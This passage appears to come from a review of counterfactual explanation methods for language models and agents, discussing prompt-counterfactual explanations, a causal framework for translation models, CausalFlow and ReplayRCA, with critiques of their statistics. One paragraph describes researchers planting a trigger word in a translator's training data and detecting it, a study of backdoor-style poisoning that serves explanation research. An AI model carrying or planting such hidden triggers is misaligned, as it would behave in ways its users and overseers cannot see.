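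The same method could work on an utterance, because a neural parser can process an average of word vectors, such as 60% "circle" and 40% "ball", in one position. None of these studies tries it. The parser would not have been trained on such mixtures, and its response to them may not predict its response to real words. Using the gradient only to decide what to try first would be safer. For the robot's commands, one gradient calculation could rank all the single-word replacements by their estimated effect on the gap, and the system would then run the parser on the most promising sentences until one passes.

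## Which easier versions of the question can be answered?

All the searches so far look for an input that makes the model produce one particular output. Researchers have also studied three easier questions, but the answer to each lacks something that a counterfactual explanation provides.

| Question | What the method changes | What the user supplies | What the answer lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words give the output a certain property? | It hides words in the prompt | A classifier that detects the property | A particular output |
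| Which input words affect which output words? | It varies the whole input slightly | Nothing | Any target |
| Which step of an agent's work caused a failure? | It replaces one step | A check of the final result | Advice on wording the request |

### The words behind a property

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, ask what in a prompt gives a model's output a property such as toxicity or negative sentiment. They treat the language model and a classifier that scores its output as one system. This reduces a whole text to a number, so the question resembles the one that label-flip methods answer. As with the margin explanations for routes, users don't have to specify the output they want.

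Their example is the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". They ran it 100 times on GPT-2 and scored the sentiment of each story. The scores varied widely, but the average was negative. Without the word "horrible", the average rose above zero, so "horrible" is the explanation for the negative average. GPT-2 still wrote many negative stories without the word, so a user who wanted negative stories to be very rare would have received a different explanation, or none.

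For a prompt S, let f(S) be the score over many sampled outputs, such as the average sentiment or the share of toxic texts, and let t be a threshold. An explanation is a set E of words for which

f(S) > t and f(S without E) < t

and no smaller set inside E has the same effect. Goethals and colleagues call such a set irreducible. It need not be the smallest explanation, since one prompt can have an irreducible set of one word and another of three.

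Their algorithm searches for these sets as follows:

1. It samples outputs from the original prompt and stops if the score does not exceed the threshold.
2. It replaces one word at a time with underscores, samples new outputs and records the score. The underscores tell the model that something is missing.
3. Each word whose removal brings the score below the threshold is an explanation by itself.
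4. It combines the remaining words into sets and tests the smaller sets first. Among sets of equal size, it starts with the words that lowered the score most. After each success, it drops all larger sets that contain the successful one.
5. It stops after five explanations or 60 seconds.

The researchers tried this on two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with one billion. In one task, the models continued news headlines, and the property was whether the article leaned right. For stories with long prompts, the algorithm hid whole sentences instead of words. It sampled 10 outputs for each version of a prompt, or 100 when the property was toxicity, because toxic outputs are rare.

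| Property | Model | Explanations per prompt (at most 5) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning article | Llama | 3.06 | 1.12 words |
| Right-leaning article | OLMo | 4.77 | 1.04 words |
| Toxic text | Llama | 5.00 | 1.08 words |
| Toxic text | OLMo | 4.43 | 1.15 words |
| Negative story | Llama | 2.47 | 2.16 sentences |
| Negative story | OLMo | 2.40 | 2.22 sentences |

Hiding a single word was usually enough to change the first two properties. For some headlines the algorithm found no counterfactual, which can happen when a model's output leans the same way regardless of the prompt.

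### Chance and the effect of a blank

Some of these explanations may be due to chance. Suppose a ten-word headline leads to a right-leaning article 70% of the time, whichever word the algorithm hides. The published lists accept a score of 5 out of 10, and each altered headline has a 15% chance of scoring that low. The algorithm would report one or two of the ten words even though none has an effect. For toxicity, the threshold is 5 in 100. If a prompt's true toxicity rate is 6%, a change with no effect meets the threshold 44% of the time.

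The largest drops are too big to be due to chance. One headline reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenged Donald Trump to a debate. OLMo's articles for this headline leaned right in 8 of 10 runs, and in none when the algorithm hid "Trump". But hiding "to" also reduced the number to 1 in 10. Perhaps any gap in a headline changes the kind of text the model writes. Adding underscores without hiding a word would test this, but the study has no such control.

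Goethals and colleagues checked whether the words they found matter in new prompts. They picked 100 new headlines that contained many of the 20 words that appeared most consistently in explanations. OLMo's articles leaned right 49.8% of the time for these headlines and 38.3% for random ones. The difference may reflect the topics, since the words included "Netanyahu" and "lawsuit". Replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4%, which is better evidence that the wording itself matters.

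In the test with stories, prompts had an average negativity score of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered it to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of random sentences, as a control, lowered it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing of any kind, although the random sentences included one from the explanation in 31.6% of cases.

### Could "passes all tests" be the property?

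A set of tests is also a classifier, because it sorts programs into those that pass and those that fail. One could therefore use the same algorithm on a code model, with "fails a test" as the unwanted property. It would look for words in the prompt whose removal makes most of the sampled programs pass.

Hiding words can only remove information. "Go to the blue circle" has five words, so there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to hide some, all or none of them, and none of the results contains "ball". At best, a model given "Go to the blue ___" has to guess the object, and it would be right a third of the time in the toy language with balls, boxes and keys. Likewise, hiding words cannot add the missing instruction to round a grocery bill to two decimal places.

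The search also gets little guidance when success is rare. Hiding a word might raise the success rate from 0.1% to 2%, a twentyfold increase, but ten sampled programs would still all fail 82% of the time.

Akli and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often removing text helps. When they deleted requirements from prompts, the share of working prompts that began to fail was larger than the share of failing prompts that began to work. The table shows averages over ten models, with approximate shares calculated from the models' original success rates.

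| Benchmark | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 short problems) | 4.7 (11% of failures) | 24.0 (20% of passes) |
| LiveCodeBench (1,055 long problems) | 29.4 (4% of failures) | 38.7 (15% of passes) |

A search that tried every possible deletion would succeed more often than this single one, but some of the extra successes would be luck. Only 14 of the LiveCodeBench problems improved for at least two models without getting worse for any. *CodeTD* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a cruder change. It reports that hiding half of the text in the middle of HumanEval prompts caused more functional errors but hardly affected the rate of syntax errors.

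Removing text can improve the program when the prompt contains something misleading, as in the problem about the shortest trip through a network of roads. When Akli and colleagues looked for the causes of such improvements, they found that the deleted line had led the model to read the input in the wrong format in 39% of the cases and had suggested the wrong algorithm in 35%. The algorithm of Goethals and colleagues could find the words responsible for failures like these, but it would require generating many programs. With ten samples per test, hiding each word of a 200-word statement in turn takes 2,000 programs, and hiding each pair of words takes another 199,000.

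The method is better suited to a prompt that already works. Most of the generated programs then pass all the tests, and hiding words in the prompt shows which ones the model needs. If a student's prompt for the grocery bill succeeds, the algorithm could identify the sentence about rounding as essential. It could also look for the source of a flaw that most of the programs share, such as printing a result instead of returning it. In both cases the answer explains what the model already does, but not how to get a different program.

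### Which input words affect which output words

A much older method needs neither a target nor a property. In *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) aimed to explain models that turn one sentence into another, mainly translation models. Their three-step method links groups of input words to the output words they influence.

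The first step creates variations of the input. A variational autoencoder, the kind of network pair CF-OPT uses for maps, turns the sentence into a code, shifts the code slightly and decodes it. From "Students said they looked forward to his class", it produced "Students said they looked around to his class" and the less sensible "Producers said they looked forward to his cities". The translator then translates every variation.

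Next, the method estimates how strongly each input word affects each output word. For every word in the original output, it fits a logistic regression:

P(output word appears) = σ(θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here φᵢ is 1 if the i-th input word is present in the variation and 0 otherwise, and θᵢ is the strength of its influence. Suppose a parser maps "Go to the red circle" to a command to go to a red box. For the colour "red" in the program, the word "red" might have a weight of 3 and the other words a combined weight of −1. The colour then appears with probability σ(2) = 0.88 when the word "red" is present and σ(−1) = 0.27 when it is missing. The regression is Bayesian, so it also estimates how uncertain each weight is.

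The last step simplifies the result. The weights form a graph that links every input word to every output word. The method divides this graph into groups so that the links it cuts have the smallest total weight, allowing for the uncertainty. In the robot example, if the links from "red" to the colour and from "circle" to the object have weights of 3 and 2.5, and the two crossed links have weights of 0.2 and 0.3, the method cuts only the crossed links, which total 0.5. This gives a two-part explanation in which "red" determines the colour and "circle" determines the object.

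Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the method on a pronouncing dictionary, where the true links between letters and sounds are known. On 100 words that they labelled by hand, the method's error rate was about ten percentage points higher than that of a specialised alignment program trained on the whole dictionary.

The researchers also planted a fault in a translator. Its training data contained about 6,000 informal French sentences whose English versions had "However" added to the front, and a million other pairs without that word. Given "However, you might think this is good", the translator used the informal "tu", and the method found a strong link from "However" to "tu". When the researchers removed "However", the translation became formal. Removing the word was a counterfactual test, and they had used the graph to choose which word to try.

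The method, applied to a commercial translator of the time, linked "charming" to the feminine French word for a dancer and "doctor" to the masculine French word for "this", although the English sentences specified no gender. Explaining one output took 50 to 100 variations, far fewer than a search through a large grammar would need.

This simplification loses information when the output is a program. The regression records only whether an original word is still there, so "ball", "box" and "key" all count as "not circle". The user learns that "circle" determines the object but not which word would produce a ball, even if one of the variations contained that word. The method also ignores the order of the output words, so it would miss a change from "Go to the key, then go to the ball" to "Go to the ball, then go to the key".

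As a practical compromise, the system could use the links to decide where to search. If the object is wrong and only "circle" affects it, the system can try replacements for that word and keep the rest. With the 30-word vocabulary from the earlier calculation, this would reduce the average number of random tries from 180 to 30. The system would again need a target to recognise the right replacement.

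### Replacing one step of an agent's work

Many current systems produce their result in several steps. An agent, for example, is a language model that can take steps such as reasoning, searching the web or running code, and each step can depend on the earlier ones. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request fixed and looks for a step whose replacement would have led to success.

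CausalFlow goes through a failed run step by step. For each step, a language model generates up to three small corrections. The system inserts a correction, keeps everything before it and redoes everything after it. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction leads to success. For example, if an agent miscalculates 3 × 12 as 32 and later adds a delivery charge, changing 32 to 36 and redoing the addition gives the right total.

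When several corrections work, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the step least. With τ for the run, sᵢ for the original step and s′ for its replacement, the problem is

minimise the change from sᵢ to s′, subject to success of τ with s′ in place of sᵢ

This has the same form as the definition of a counterfactual explanation, but it changes part of the model's work instead of the input.

The similarity score compares two steps position by position and subtracts a penalty if their lengths differ. The score depends on where an edit occurs. If a step has ten different words, removing the last one gives a score of about 0.86, while removing the first shifts all the others and gives 0. In a separate test, ordinary edit distance, which counts insertions and deletions, led to the same correction as this score for 88% of the steps that had more than one correction to choose from.

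CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The table compares it with self-refinement, where a model criticises and revises its own answer, and self-reflection, where the model analyses its error before trying again. Each method started from its own set of failures.

| Benchmark | CausalFlow | Self-refinement | Self-reflection | Check of CausalFlow's repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% | Prediction by a language model |
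| MBPP (short Python programs) | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% | Running the program on tests |
| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% | Judgement by a language model |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web questions) | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% | Judgement by a language model |

MBPP is the most relevant benchmark here because its outputs are programs, and running them shows whether a repair works. It accounts for 201 of the 555 repairs. It is also the only benchmark where CausalFlow did worse than the simpler methods. However, CausalFlow made smaller edits there, with an average similarity to the original of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for self-refinement.

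*CausalFlow* lists 947 MBPP problems, with 523 successes and 488 failures, but those outcomes total 1,011, and the benchmark has only 974 problems. If 947 and 523 are right, there were 424 failures and the repair rate was 47%, still far below that of self-refinement.

Small edits are useful for diagnosis, but on MBPP the step that CausalFlow changes may be the program itself. The agent reasons, writes the code and runs the tests, and a sample of 100 failed runs had only 141 candidate steps for correction. When the correction changes the code, CausalFlow is doing ordinary program repair rather than producing an explanation.

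On the other benchmarks, the repairs are less certain. Bonagiri and colleagues inspected 30 repairs from each of the two web benchmarks and estimated that the true rates were 19.9% and 38.4%. The prompt for the model that suggested corrections also included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. The published prompts for the other two methods do not include the answer, so the comparison favours CausalFlow. When the researchers removed the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on SealQA Hard and from 64.7% to 58.7% on MedBrowseComp. On MBPP it rose from 54.3% to 60.6%, so the program repairs do not seem to depend on having the answer in the prompt.

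### Repairs that would have happened anyway

An agent restarted from the middle of a failed run may succeed without any correction, just because it makes different choices the second time. CausalFlow tries many corrections per run, which makes a lucky success more likely. In one sample, failed GSM8K runs had about eight candidate steps each, so three corrections per step gives about 25 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of succeeding by luck, about 40% of the failed runs would appear to be repaired.

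*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures this effect with a placebo. Canale and Soulis restore the agent's surroundings to the moment before a chosen step, insert a corrected action and let the agent continue, five times in all. They then do the same with the agent's original action as the placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates. They point out that *CausalFlow* and similar studies report no such comparison.

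In one case, an agent in a simulated shop had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an inadequate email. Nine of the 13 models that diagnosed the failure suggested a better email. With that correction, the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one in five when it repeated its own email. Another model instead changed a refund the agent had issued one step earlier. With that change, the agent failed all five times, compared with three successes in five when it repeated its original refund.

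Across 62 failures, repeating the original action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. The best model's corrections succeeded 55.8% of the time, 51.3 percentage points more than repeating the original action at the same steps. Well-chosen corrections therefore cause most of their own successes, but a method that tries every step can easily find some that succeed by chance. How often reruns succeed by chance depends on the task. Canale and Soulis cite another collection of failures in which unguided reruns repaired only 6.9%.

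They also prevent the diagnosing model from passing the agent a message. Their system discards free text, such as the stated reason for a refund, so a correction can help only through what it does. CausalFlow doesn't discard such text, so a corrected reasoning step could contain the solution to the whole task.

For code models, a placebo would be asking for another program without giving any diagnosis, as in Verma's experiment with plain retries. Without that comparison, the 41.2% on MBPP shows that a small correction was often enough, but not that CausalFlow found it more effectively than a plain retry would have.

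A corrected step could still help a developer find a counterfactual explanation. If the correction to the grocery program's reasoning is "round the total to two decimal places", the developer can add that sentence to the original prompt and run the model from scratch several times. If the new programs pass, the new prompt satisfies the goal constraint, and the user can reuse the added sentence. Bonagiri and colleagues did not try this.
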